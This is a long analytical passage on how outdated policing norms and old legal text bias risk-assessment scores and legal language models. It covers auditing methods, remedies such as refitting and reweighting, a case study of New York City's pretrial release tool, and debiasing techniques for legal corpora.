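The county introduced a new machine-learning model in the southern suburbs in 2023, just as prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, and the model overvalued homes there. In Chicago, where the county had introduced the same model in 2021, it removed about half of the overvaluation of cheap homes. Someone who audited only one of these areas could have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changes in the market. Liu concludes that audits should be timed to market changes instead of held on fixed dates. For a court, this would mean repeating step 3 soon after a reform or a change in policing.

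Monitoring a model's overall performance may not catch fairness drift. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predicted complications in 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The pneumonia model, trained on data from 2013, became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. The researchers updated a second version of the model whenever its overall calibration got worse. The updates made it more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

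### Ordinary drift and bias that continues

In the invented county, the old model overpredicts by 14 percentage points for group A. To find out whether this is legacy bias, the auditor can break down the rearrests by offence. Suppose that in 2020 and 2021, police rearrested 14% of group A for possession alone and 28% for other offences. If the 14% disappeared after the reform and the 28% stayed the same, the abandoned possession arrests explain the whole error. If rearrests for theft and violence fell instead, the error comes from ordinary drift rather than legacy bias.

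When records do not separate offences this clearly, the auditor can compare the county with a similar one that kept the old practice. If group A's rearrest rate there fell from 42% to 37% over the same years, about 5 of the 14 points would probably have disappeared without the reform, and the reform may explain the other 9. This assumes the two counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. Liu used similar reasoning to compare areas that had the new property model with areas still waiting for it.

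Removing old data does not remove bias that is still being produced. The model trained only on data from 2022 and 2023 predicts 28% for group A and 20% for group B, and labels from before the reform cannot explain the remaining 8-point gap. Members of group A may commit more offences, or police may still watch them more closely. New arrest records cannot show which explanation is correct, because the same police produce them.

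Surveys that ask people about their own offending offer a partial check on official records. Bao and colleagues note that adding these answers to the records gives a more accurate measure of crime. If two groups report similar conduct but police rearrest one more often, current policing is the more likely explanation for the gap, although people may not answer honestly.

### Small groups and statistical significance

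With 1,000 people from group A, a rearrest rate of 28% has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 31%, so the old prediction of 42% is clearly wrong. If the county had only 25 people from group A and police rearrested 7 of them, the rate would still be 28%, but the interval would be about 14% to 48%, and the auditor could not rule out the old prediction. Dividing the data by group, period and risk category quickly produces samples this small.

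A significance test can also make the evidence look too strong. Joshi divided the data into 250 parts, trained a model on each set of 249, and tested it on the remaining part. Joshi then treated the 250 results as a sample for significance tests. The test statistic for the 4.9-point gap in predictions was 87. An ordinary comparison of two proportions gives about 8 for the roughly 25,750 people in Joshi's tables (the paper's text gives 250,000). The 250 results were also not independent, because the models shared nearly all their training data.

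The 4.9-point gap is too large to be due to chance by either calculation. But Joshi also reports a gap of 0.1 percentage points between two error rates as statistically significant, and chance could easily produce a gap that small in a sample of this size.

The result of an audit also depends on the measure of fairness. Joshi's models were biased against Black people by most definitions of fairness and against white people by others, so an auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can support either conclusion. For legacy bias, calibration by group is a sensible measure to choose in advance, because it shows directly whether the probabilities learned from old data still hold.

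### Outcomes that arrive years late

If a parole score predicts rearrest within three years, the first people released after a reform in January 2025 will not have complete outcomes until January 2028. By then the state may have changed its law again. An auditor can use rearrests within one year instead, but must do the same for the earlier period, because comparing three years of old arrests with one year of new ones would make almost any reform look successful. Bao and colleagues point out a similar problem in the widely used COMPAS dataset, which followed people for different lengths of time depending on whether police had rearrested them.

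Survival analysis uses each person's record for as long as it lasts. Suppose police rearrest 10% of people in the first six months after release, and 5% of the rest in the next six. The one-year rate is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Someone released seven months ago can count towards the first figure even without a full year of data.

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compared how soon people of different races reoffended when they had the same risk score. The scores alone did not account for the racial differences in timing. An auditor could compare people released before and after a reform in the same way.

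### People who were never released

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. In the Pennsylvania data, only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail have a recorded failure to appear, but this doesn't measure how reliable they are, because they were in jail and staff could bring them to court.

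Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling detained defendants, whose court attendance can't be observed. A developer can assume that all of them would have come to court, assume that none would have, leave them out, give more weight to released people who resemble them, or copy the outcomes of the most similar released people. The choice of method changed the predictions more than switching between three types of model did. The first two assumptions are unrealistic, but they could serve as lower and upper bounds on the rate of missed hearings. For example, if a court releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 120 of them miss a hearing, the rate for all 1,000 lies between 12% and 52%.

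Selective labels are a particular problem when the reform concerns bail, because an auditor who compares only released people could mistake a change in who is released for a change in risk.

The missing outcomes also differ by race. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimates wrongful detention rates of 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for Black defendants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that two groups can look equal among the people whose outcomes are known and still be unequal overall.

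Using a model to fill in the missing outcomes of detained people can create a false gap between groups. If judges detain a share *r* of a group and the model overstates the risk of the detained people by *e* on average, the false gap between groups A and B is *r*_A*e*_A − *r*_B*e*_B. For example, if judges detain 40% of A and 10% of B, and the model overstates risk by 10 percentage points for both, the false gap is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points.

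New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Arnold and colleagues used this to estimate what share of defendants would get into trouble if all were released. Suppose 20% of those released by a judge who releases 70% get into trouble, compared with 23% for a judge who releases 85%. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 26%. Repeating this for each group before and after a reform would largely remove the effect of changes in who is released. But the method works only where assignment is close to random and some judges release nearly everyone, and the actual trend may not follow a straight line.

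### Tools with undisclosed training data

Vendors do not always reveal which years their training data cover. An outside auditor can still check calibration by group and period if the court provides scores and outcomes, and can swap identities and dates in test cases if the vendor allows it. The other steps require the training records or the ability to refit the model. An outsider may therefore prove that a score has overstated one group's risk since a reform, but not that old data caused the error.

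The auditor could train a similar model on the county's own records from before the reform. If that model makes the same errors as the vendor's score, old data become a more likely explanation. The vendor could still have used recent data from a place where police never changed their practice.

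## Correcting risk scores

The right correction depends on where the old norm entered the score. Old labels can raise the predicted rate for everyone or inflate the weight on a single predictor. Old convictions can stay in people's files even after a developer fixes both problems.

The invented county from the audit shows how much the remedies differ. Suppose it has records of ten yearly batches of 1,000 released people, a fifth of them from group A, and police stopped making possession arrests five years ago. They used to rearrest 42% of group A and now rearrest 28%, while the rate for group B has stayed at 20%. The county's score was fitted to the five older years. Each remedy would give these predictions:

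| Remedy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 20% |
| Changing only the intercept | 38% | 17.5% |
| Refitting on all ten years | 35% | 20% |
| Refitting with less weight on older years | 31.4% | 20% |
| Refitting on the last three years | 28% | 20% |
| Removing possession arrests from the label, all ten years | 28% | 20% |
| Reweighting the groups to equal rates, all ten years | 23% | 23% |
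| True rate now | 28% | 20% |

The county recommends detention at 30% or higher, so the first three corrections in the table would still put everyone in group A in the detention range.

### Changing the overall rate

Recalibration changes the probabilities attached to a score but keeps the ranking. The simplest version changes only the intercept, the constant α in a logistic regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

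The left side is the log odds of rearrest. Lowering α by 0.165 makes the county's average prediction match the new average of 21.6%. But this lowers everyone's log odds by the same amount, so the gap between the groups stays at 1.06, although the new rates imply a gap of 0.44. The average is correct only because the two groups' errors cancel out. Group A's prediction is still 10 percentage points too high, and group B's, which was right before the adjustment, is now 2.5 points too low.

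Changing the intercept removes legacy bias only if the old norm raised everyone's log odds equally. Several weights had changed between the two generations in Chicago, and Montana and colleagues concluded that adjusting the intercept for the overall crime trend would not be enough.

A more flexible version sets a new rate for each band of scores, so it can raise the rate for some bands and lower it for others. But two people with the same score still get the same prediction, even if one lost points for old drug convictions and the other for missing court last year.

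Before recalibrating a risk score, an agency should check whether the mix of people being scored has changed. If rearrests fall from 30% to 27% because courts now see fewer people with long records, and the score predicted 27% for the new mix, the score does not need correcting. The Ministry of Justice's *Technical guide to proven reoffending* similarly describes how the ministry uses a reconviction score, OGRS4/G, to allow for differences in the mix of offenders when it publishes adult reoffending rates for England and Wales.

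### Refitting on newer cases

Refitting a model re-estimates all its weights. This removes the effect of old labels only to the extent that the developer leaves them out of the training data, so refitting on all ten years still gives 35% for group A. Old convictions stay in the files, but their weight will now reflect how well they predict current outcomes.

According to Stanford Law School's *VPRAI Factsheet* (2019), Virginia created its pretrial tool in 2002, had fully implemented it by 2005 and developed a revised version in 2015 and 2016. The developers left detained defendants out of the training data both times, so refitting the tool could update its weights but not supply the missing data on those defendants.

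With a rolling window, the developer refits the model each year on recent cases, say those from the last three years. This works without knowing when a norm changed, but the correction is delayed. One year after the county's reform, two-thirds of the window would still come from before it, and the model would predict 37% for group A. Waiting for one-year outcomes adds another year to the delay.

### Giving older cases less weight

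A developer can also keep every case but count the older ones for less. With a half-life of *h* years, a case that is *a* years old gets the weight

*w* = 2^(−*a*/*h*)

If *h* is 3, this year's cases count in full, those from three years ago count half, and those from nine years ago count an eighth. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average:

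*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For the county's ten batches, aged 0 to 9, the weights add up to about 4,366 and their squares to about 2,676. This gives an effective sample size of about 7,120, so weighting the 10,000 cases reduces precision by less than a third.

However, about 24% of the total weight is still on batches aged five years or more, all from before the reform. That is less than the 50% they would have without weighting, but enough to lift group A's prediction from 28% to 31.4%. A shorter half-life reduces this error at the cost of precision:

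| Method | Effective cases | Weight on years before the reform | Prediction for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 3 years | 7,120 | 24% | 31.4% |
| Half-life of 2 years | 5,480 | 15% | 30.1% |
| Half-life of 1 year | 2,990 | 3% | 28.4% |
| Only cases since the reform | 5,000 | 0% | 28.0% |

A hard cut-off at the reform date is clearly better here than a one-year half-life, since it leaves a larger effective sample and no pre-reform cases. It also gives a smaller typical error for group A (from bias and chance combined) than the three-year half-life, unless the county releases fewer than about ten people from that group each year.

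A hard cut-off is better when a norm changed suddenly on a known date and enough people have been released since. Weighting cases by their age suits gradual changes, such as the two-decade fall in Chicago's drug arrests, where any cut-off date would be arbitrary. A developer can also combine the two methods by dropping cases from before a reform and weighting the rest by age.

### Dropping or recoding predictors

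Limiting training data to recent years or giving older cases less weight changes which people a model learns from, but a 2005 possession conviction still influences the score of someone arrested today. To remove that influence, the developer has to stop counting convictions under repealed laws or let all convictions expire after some years. An expiry rule doesn't require a list of repealed laws, but it also removes burglary and assault convictions that may still be informative.

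The developer should then refit the model, because the remaining weights were estimated with the old item included. But refitting can restore part of the old item's effect. If many people with possession convictions also missed a hearing in the same case, a model that no longer counts the conviction may put more weight on the missed hearing. The developer would have to exclude the missed hearing as well.

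### Changing the label

A developer who knows which offence each rearrest was for can often keep the old cases. Police in the county used to rearrest 14% of group A for possession alone. If the county relabels these people as not rearrested, the group's old rate falls to 28%, the same as the new one. This removes the old norm from the label, and the model can still learn from all 10,000 cases.

The corrected old rate may be slightly too low. A man jailed for possession in March could not be arrested for theft in August, so the records may miss some thefts that would otherwise have happened. Police may also have used possession charges when they suspected another offence. Relabelling helps only if the removed offence caused much of the error, and in Chicago it did not seem to.

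Predicting only violent rearrests goes further, because it also excludes arrests for theft and public disorder. Police probably have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for possession. But the score no longer covers other crimes, so a court that also wants to know about burglary will need a second one.

England and Wales have considered a change of label for reasons unrelated to legacy bias. In *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, the Ministry of Justice tested replacements for two scores. One predicts offences with direct sexual contact between offender and victim, and the other predicts offences involving indecent images of children or indirect contact with a child. The report left the prison and probation service to decide whether to introduce them.

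### Reweighting by group

Group reweighting makes the labels in the training data equally common in every group. In the version that Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, each case from group *g* with label *y* gets the weight

*w* = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

Over the county's ten years, police rearrested 700 of the 2,000 people in group A. The rate for both groups together was 23%, so if rearrest did not depend on group, police would have rearrested 460 people in group A. Each rearrested person in group A therefore gets a weight of 460/700, or 0.66, and each person in the group who was not rearrested gets 1.18.

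Reweighting doesn't require knowing which law or practice distorted the labels, but it removes the entire difference between the groups, whatever the cause. The model then predicts 23% for everyone, which is below the observed rearrest rate for group A and above it for group B. If the remaining 8-point difference in rearrests comes from current policing, 23% may be fairer than the observed rates. If it comes from a real difference in conduct, reweighting has replaced the error in the old labels with a new one.

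### Tests on loans

Two recent tests of such remedies used lending data instead of court records. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million US loans to predict which borrowers would default. They trained the first model on loans issued before 2010, then compared four ways of maintaining it from 2010 to 2018:

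| Method | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retraining every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Updates only after large changes in the data | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. The last column adds up the yearly changes in AUC and calibration error. Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but, as expected, left the ranking almost unchanged. It also made performance vary more from year to year, probably because each correction partly fitted chance patterns from the year before. Rolling retraining improved both the ranking and the probabilities.

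The fourth method needed only one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, and had the smallest yearly changes. This result is weaker than it looks because Rahman and Tabassum chose the triggers for an update after seeing how the data changed over all nine years, while a court would have to choose them in advance. The confidence intervals for steadiness also overlap, with only nine years of data.

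The rolling model learned from loans issued the year before, which assumes that the lender already knows which of those borrowers will default. A parole board that predicts rearrest within three years could not retrain its model that quickly. Rahman and Tabassum did not test fairness between groups.

In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) tested fairness on lending data for 2015 to 2024. Adjusting the model separately for each demographic group reduced the average difference in their rates of positive predictions by 2.6 percentage points, with no change in the AUC. But John describes the method as adjusting each group's decision threshold, which cannot change the AUC, so the unchanged AUC is no evidence that the correction preserved accuracy. John also calls the recession in the data "simulated", so it is unclear how well the result applies to real borrowers.

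Both tests are decent evidence about how often to update a model when circumstances change. But neither involved an abandoned norm, so they are weak evidence about whether updating removes bias inherited from old data.

### New York City's tool

New York City has replaced its pretrial tool twice. Siddiqi (2004), in *CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, explains that the version used until 2003 relied on research validated in 1974. The 2003 tool had six questions, including whether the defendant had a phone, had full-time work or schooling, expected someone to come to the first hearing, and had been issued a warrant for missing court, however long ago.

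*Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020) describes how Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York built the replacement for the agency's earlier assessment. The new version was in use in the courts by the end of 2019. They started with 1.85 million arrest records from 2009 to 2015 and kept about a million after removing duplicates, incomplete records and cases that ended at the first hearing.

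They also excluded the newest year, because they could follow people arrested in 2015 for only six months after the year ended, compared with 18 months for earlier years. The weights come from 363,732 cases from 2009 to 2013, and the tests used cases from 2014. So the new tool was built mostly on data from the years of mass stop-and-frisk, although it predicts missed court dates, which depend less directly on police patrols than rearrests do.

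The researchers tested about 2,000 possible predictors and kept eight. They chose logistic regression over less transparent methods so that judges and lawyers could check each score. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each of these:

| Predictor | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Last warrant for missing court: past year / 1–2 years / 2–5 years | 6 / 4 / 3 |
| Two or more such warrants in five years | 2 |
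| Any conviction in the past year | 2 |
| Misdemeanour convictions in three years: one / two / three or more | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Felony conviction in ten years | 1 |
| Pending case | 3 |
| No address / under three years at the last two addresses | 5 / 2 |
| Not reachable by phone | 3 |

The risk score no longer counts employment or whether the defendant has someone at the hearing. Old warrants and convictions now expire too, so a misdemeanour conviction under a repealed law stops counting after three years even if nobody clears it.

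After the researchers had finished the model, New York passed a law expunging certain marijuana convictions. They did not refit the weights, but the tool stopped counting those convictions and the warrants connected with them. This changed fewer than 1% of recommendations, but it can matter a great deal to one person. For example, someone charged with a nonviolent felony might have moved recently and have no record except a marijuana conviction from eight months ago, with a missed hearing in that case. If the tool counted the conviction and the warrant, the score would be 14 and the tool would advise the judge to consider all options. Without them, the score is 23 and the tool recommends release without conditions.

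The researchers compared both tools on the same 2014 cases:

| | 2003 tool | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| Recommended for release without conditions | 34.8% | 88.4% |
| Missed court, among those recommended and released | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Came to court, but tool advised against such release | 36.9% | 3.1% |
| Same, Black defendants | 42.0% | 3.6% |
| Same, white defendants | 26.6% | 2.7% |

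The AUC barely moved, so the large change in the recommendations came almost entirely from new cut-offs rather than better prediction. For each level of charge, the researchers counted how many people had missed court under existing practice, then looked for the cut-off at which about the same number of people recommended for release would miss court. In the misdemeanour cases, 5,648 people had missed court, so they chose a cut-off of 12 points, which gave 5,836. A cut-off of 24 points would have given 1,437, and a cut-off of 5 points would have given 7,001.

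The new tool could recommend releasing so many more people without a projected rise in missed hearings because judges were already releasing 84% of defendants before their cases ended. The old tool had recommended release far less often than judges granted it. With lower cut-offs, the old score would probably have produced much the same result.

The racial gap in wrong advice against release fell from 15.4 percentage points under the old tool to 0.9 under the new one, partly because the new tool advises against releasing so few people. Under the old tool, 68.3% of Black defendants and 58.9% of white defendants did not get a release recommendation, compared with 13.4% and 9.1% under the new one. That gap more than halved in percentage points, but Black defendants went from being 1.16 times as likely as white defendants not to get a release recommendation to being 1.47 times as likely.

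The tool performed better on later data than its age would suggest. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, retested it on cases from 2022 and 2023. Its AUC had risen to 0.796, as Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) report in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, and 90% of the people it had recommended for release came to every hearing. It is unclear why an old model got better at ranking people. The 2020 bail reform required police to ticket many people instead of holding them, and the tool does not score those people, so the defendants it does score may differ more from one another than before.

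The probabilities had become less accurate, however. The original form showed judges the share of people with each score who came to court, based on 2014 cases. The agency announced new rates in *Updating the Data* (2026), and the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists them:

| Score | Original rate | Rate since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 42% | 30% |
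| 4–6 | 50% | 33% |
| 7–8 | 57% | 42% |
| 9–11 | 63% | 48% |
| 12–15 | 71% | 62% |
| 16–18 | 76% | 72% |
| 19–20 | 82% | 83% |
| 21–22 | 87% | 89% |
| 23–24 | 89% | 93% |
| 25 | 93% | 96% |

Changing the intercept could not have produced these new rates, because it would have moved them all in the same direction. The old form overstated the risk of missing court for people with 19 points or more, who made up about three-quarters of defendants in 2014, and understated it for everyone else. Part of the change could be due to a difference in method, since the original rates included estimates for people who had stayed in jail.

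The agency did not change the points or cut-offs, so each score leads to the same recommendation as before. Someone charged with a misdemeanour who has 12 points still gets a release recommendation, although the stated chance of coming to court has fallen from 71% to 62%. To keep missed hearings at their earlier level, the city would have to recalculate the cut-offs.

Correcting the tool did not remove racial disparities from judges' decisions. Goh and colleagues found that from 2021 to 2023, when the tool recommended unconditional release for people charged with violent felonies, judges granted it only 30% of the time. The rate was 26% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants. About half of that gap remained after the researchers accounted for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors. Judges seemed to count old convictions and unstable housing against defendants again,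 although the tool had already deducted points for them. The data do not show whether judges looked at the recommendations.

### What newer data cost

Dropping old cases hurts small groups most. A yearly refit in the invented county would use only 200 people from group A. Even if their true rearrest rate stayed at 28%, chance alone would push the observed rate to 30% or higher in more than a quarter of years, and the county would recommend detaining the whole group. With five years of cases, this would happen about one time in twelve. Two people with the same record could get different recommendations because police arrested one of them when the county was using a rate that was high by chance.

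An agency can check a score often without changing it each time. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies recommends revalidating tools every two to three years, according to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. If the check finds only a small difference, keeping the old score may be fairer than adjusting it.

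Even a large sample can include too few people with some scores. In New York's 2014 test sample of about 70,000 cases, fewer than 50 people had each of the three lowest scores, so the researchers combined scores into ten bands. Using the same rates for men and women also hid a difference between them. Among people with 9 to 11 points, 65% of men but only 54% of women were expected to come to every hearing. The form showed 63% for both, which is closer to the men's rate because most defendants are men.

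Narrower labels make the samples even smaller. If 1% of released people are rearrested for violence, five years of the county's data contain about 10 such cases from group A. The 95% confidence interval for that group's rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, too wide to show whether its risk had doubled or halved. Older cases are most valuable for rare outcomes like this, and the county has less reason to discard them if the law and police practice on serious violence have changed little.

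New data also reflect decisions that the old score influenced. Suppose the county's old score leads judges to detain most of group A and release only the people they trust most. If police rearrest 15% of those released, a model refitted on their records will estimate a 15% risk for the whole group and understate the risk of those detained. If judges instead release more of the group under close supervision, the extra violations recorded may make the model overstate the group's risk.

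New York's researchers used about half of their 2009–2013 cases to build models that estimated how detained people would have behaved if released, which left only half for fitting the score. The old tool probably had limited influence on that data, since judges released more than twice as many people as it recommended. A county whose judges follow the score closely has a harder problem, because its newest records depend most on the score it is trying to replace.

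## Correcting models trained on legal text

A developer cannot remove an old attitude from a legal model just by deleting old judgments. Courts still follow many of them, and later opinions cite them. The training data also has to include discriminatory rules if the model is to interpret the decisions that abolished them, which is partly why Henderson and colleagues kept opinions containing such rules in their collection. A model trained without any text about bans on interracial marriage could not explain why a 1950 ruling based on one is no longer good law.

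A good correction leaves the model's knowledge of an old rule intact but stops the model from applying that rule, or the attitude behind it, to new cases.

### Filtering the training text

Many developers run toxicity filters, programs that score text for offensiveness, and drop whatever scores too high. Henderson and colleagues gave four such filters the marriage ban as quoted in *Loving* and the ruling on citizenship from *Dred Scott*. Scores run from 0 to 1:

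| Filter | *Loving* (1967) | *Dred Scott* (1857) |
|---|---|---|
| profanity-check | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Perspective | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Detoxify | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| ToxiGen | 0.94 | 0.54 |

A developer who deleted everything scoring above 0.51 would remove *Loving* with all four filters but *Dred Scott* with only one. The scores also depend on passage length. When the researchers added two sentences of context on each side of the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen had flagged most strongly, the scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points, even for some passages that were still plainly offensive.

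Filtering by date avoids these problems, and Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022) tested it on 12 million US opinions in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*. They trained word embeddings on all the opinions up to 2020, then trained new ones on only the opinions since 1865, 1896, 1930, 1954, 1968, 1980 and 2000. For each version, they measured whether surnames common among one racial group were closer to words for granting a motion or denying one, and to positive or negative legal words. Each comparison gives an effect size between −2 and 2, where 0.5 counts as medium.

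Dropping the older opinions made little difference. Black and Hispanic surnames had moderately to strongly worse associations than European surnames at every cut-off. Removing older opinions slightly narrowed the gap for positive and negative words but left it about the same for granting and denying. For Asian surnames, the gap in granting and denying was largest in the embeddings trained only on opinions since 2000.

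This is good evidence that most of these associations do not depend on old opinions. They do not necessarily reflect prejudice among today's judges either. If many of the opinions that name Black or Hispanic parties concern prisoners' motions, which courts usually deny, those parties' surnames would end up near "denied" even if the judges were fair. Recent opinions also quote older ones, so excluding opinions from before 2000 does not remove all the old language.

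Matthews and colleagues also found that men's names were closer than women's to career words at every cut-off, although Baker Gillis found that employment words had stopped leaning male by about 1980. Unlike Baker Gillis's test, theirs compared career words with family words, so a female lean in the family words alone could produce the result. Judges' names could also contribute, because opinions give them in full with titles, and women have received only 12.3% of federal judicial appointments.

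A developer could instead keep every opinion and put its date at the top, so that the model can learn which language belongs to which period. This preserves the old law, but the dates don't distinguish changes in legal rules between 1950 and 2020 from changes in attitude.

### Swapping identities in the training text

Suppose judges use the word "office" 80 times in sentences about men and 20 times in sentences about women. A developer can copy every sentence, swap gendered words such as "he" and "she" in the copies, and train the model on both versions. Men and women then each appear with "office" 100 times.

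Swapping identities in legal text can also create false law. "A wife may not own property" becomes "a husband may not own property", which was never the rule. Swapping surnames would also break citations. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point about masking names, which would turn a sentence about what Justice Warren wrote in *Brown* into one about an unknown judge in an unknown case. The developer would have to swap identities only where an opinion describes the facts, and leave rules, quotations and citations unchanged.

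Even after a careful swap, a model could still learn bias indirectly. For example, it could learn that parents who took parental leave get a certain result, and in real cases most of those parents are mothers. There are few measurements of how well the method works on judgments.

### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced a way to correct embeddings after training. The developer takes ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, and finds the direction *g* that these differences mostly share. Each word *w* that should be neutral then loses its component in that direction:

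*w*′ = (*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*|

Words such as "mother" keep their gender. A last step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to any neutral word.

In the earlier two-number example, "he" was (1, 0), "she" was (0, 1) and "office" was (0.8, 0.6). The gender direction is (0.71, −0.71). Removing this direction from "office" gives (0.71, 0.71), which is equally close to both pronouns.

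Bolukbasi and colleagues tested a correction for gender bias on embeddings of news text by generating 150 analogies of the form "he is to *x* as she is to *y*". Before the correction, 19% of the analogies were judged to be stereotypes by most raters, and afterwards 6% were. "He is to doctor as she is to nurse" became "he is to doctor as she is to physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed.

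*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias remained after the correction. An algorithm given no information about gender sorted the corrected embeddings of 1,000 words, those that had leaned most strongly male or female, into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction and 50% for guessing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words also predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

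Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, adjusted word embeddings trained on legislation and other legal documents from several countries to reduce gender bias. The words' components in the gender direction fell almost to zero, but an algorithm could still separate words that had leaned male from those that had leaned female nearly as well as before.

The researchers then used the corrected embeddings to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and accuracy hardly changed. That may mean that the correction did no harm, or that the predictions had never depended on the gender direction. To find out, they would have had to check whether individual predictions for men and women changed. In their one test by sex, a model rated the emotion in sentences that differed only in whether they were about a man or a woman. The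 correction generally narrowed the gap between the ratings, but the sentences were not about law.

The method also does not account for the age of an association. It removes a link between women and housework whether the link comes from a judge's view in 1950 or from a survey of who does housework today.

### Training in date order

Developers usually shuffle their training documents. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, instead trained a model on the oldest period, then continued with the next, and so on up to the present. They tested this on six tasks, which included labelling British and EU laws by topic and predicting which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. These are the macro-F1 scores on later documents for three of the tasks:

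| Training | UK laws | EU laws | Human rights violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older half only | 72.9 | 59.2 | 47.7 |
| Newer half only | 73.3 | 64.1 | 52.3 |
| Everything, shuffled | 75.0 | 67.7 | 53.3 |
| Everything, in date order | 78.7 | 66.3 | 52.4 |
| Date order with replay | 80.3 | 68.3 | 55.9 |

The newer half of the documents was more useful than the older half, but using both was better still, so a developer who discards old documents loses accuracy. Training in date order alone helped on only three of the six tasks, because the model sometimes fitted the latest period too closely. Replay reduces this problem by mixing stored examples from earlier periods into each new stage of training. The human rights scores varied by about eight points between runs, so the differences among them could be due to chance.

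Replay reinforces the old patterns a model has learned, including outdated stereotypes, which is a drawback when the aim is to remove legacy bias. Training in date order without replay might weaken such stereotypes, but Santosh and colleagues measured only accuracy. Ovcharov's Ukrainian models also kept their performance on pre-war cases after training in date order, so later training does not necessarily erase what a model learned earlier.

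The researchers also tried methods that penalise a model for relying on patterns that hold in some periods and not in others. On most of the tasks, these models did worse than one trained on shuffled documents, even though the penalty seems directly suited to correcting outdated norms. The penalty discourages learning new law as well as old attitudes.

Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system that separates law from different periods. It freezes the main model and adds a small trainable component, called an adapter, whenever a jump in the model's error suggests that the law in the incoming text has changed. For each question, it picks the adapter that best fits the date and subject, so it can apply the law of 2005 to a dispute from that year. In principle, a court could switch off the older adapters for new cases, but any stereotype the main model learned before the freeze would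 remain.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. The sure way is to retrain it without them, which is too expensive to repeat often for a large model. A common shortcut is to train the existing model a little further to minimise

*L*_keep − λ*L*_forget

where *L*_keep is its error on the documents it should remember, *L*_forget is its error on those it should forget, and λ sets how hard to push. The model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while the first term holds the rest in place.

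Unlearning suits a document with clear limits, such as a sealed juvenile record, because the developer knows what to put in the "forget" set and can check whether the model still reproduces it. It is less suited to an attitude, which has no such limits. Suppose 1,000 old opinions say outright that a wife's earnings are only a supplement to her husband's, and 50,000 others never say so but award women less. Unlearning the 1,000 would leave the pattern in the 50,000, while unlearning all 51,000 would remove much valid law.

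The evidence from related methods is discouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues' small model still got more than half of the tested facts correct after they removed the sentences that stated them. Santosh and colleagues suspect that a similar problem limited performance on one of their human rights tasks, where a model seemed unable to unlearn misleading cues it had picked up early on.

### Retrieving the law of the right date

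Corrections can also be made when the model is used, through retrieval, in which the system looks up the relevant law and adds it to the prompt. Ordinary retrieval finds the passages most similar to the question, but two versions of the same section are nearly identical, so it may return the outdated one. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that legal retrieval should instead depend on recorded events, such as an enactment, a repeal or a binding decision, that determine which law was in force on a given day.

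Keeping such a record takes work because an amending statute usually gives only the new wording, so someone has to apply every amendment in sequence to reconstruct the text of 2012. Language models are not yet reliable at this. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models produced an exactly correct text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A statute may also enter into force on one date and apply from another. A court can change what a constitutional clause means while its wording stays the same, so dated texts alone will not reveal an overruled interpretation.

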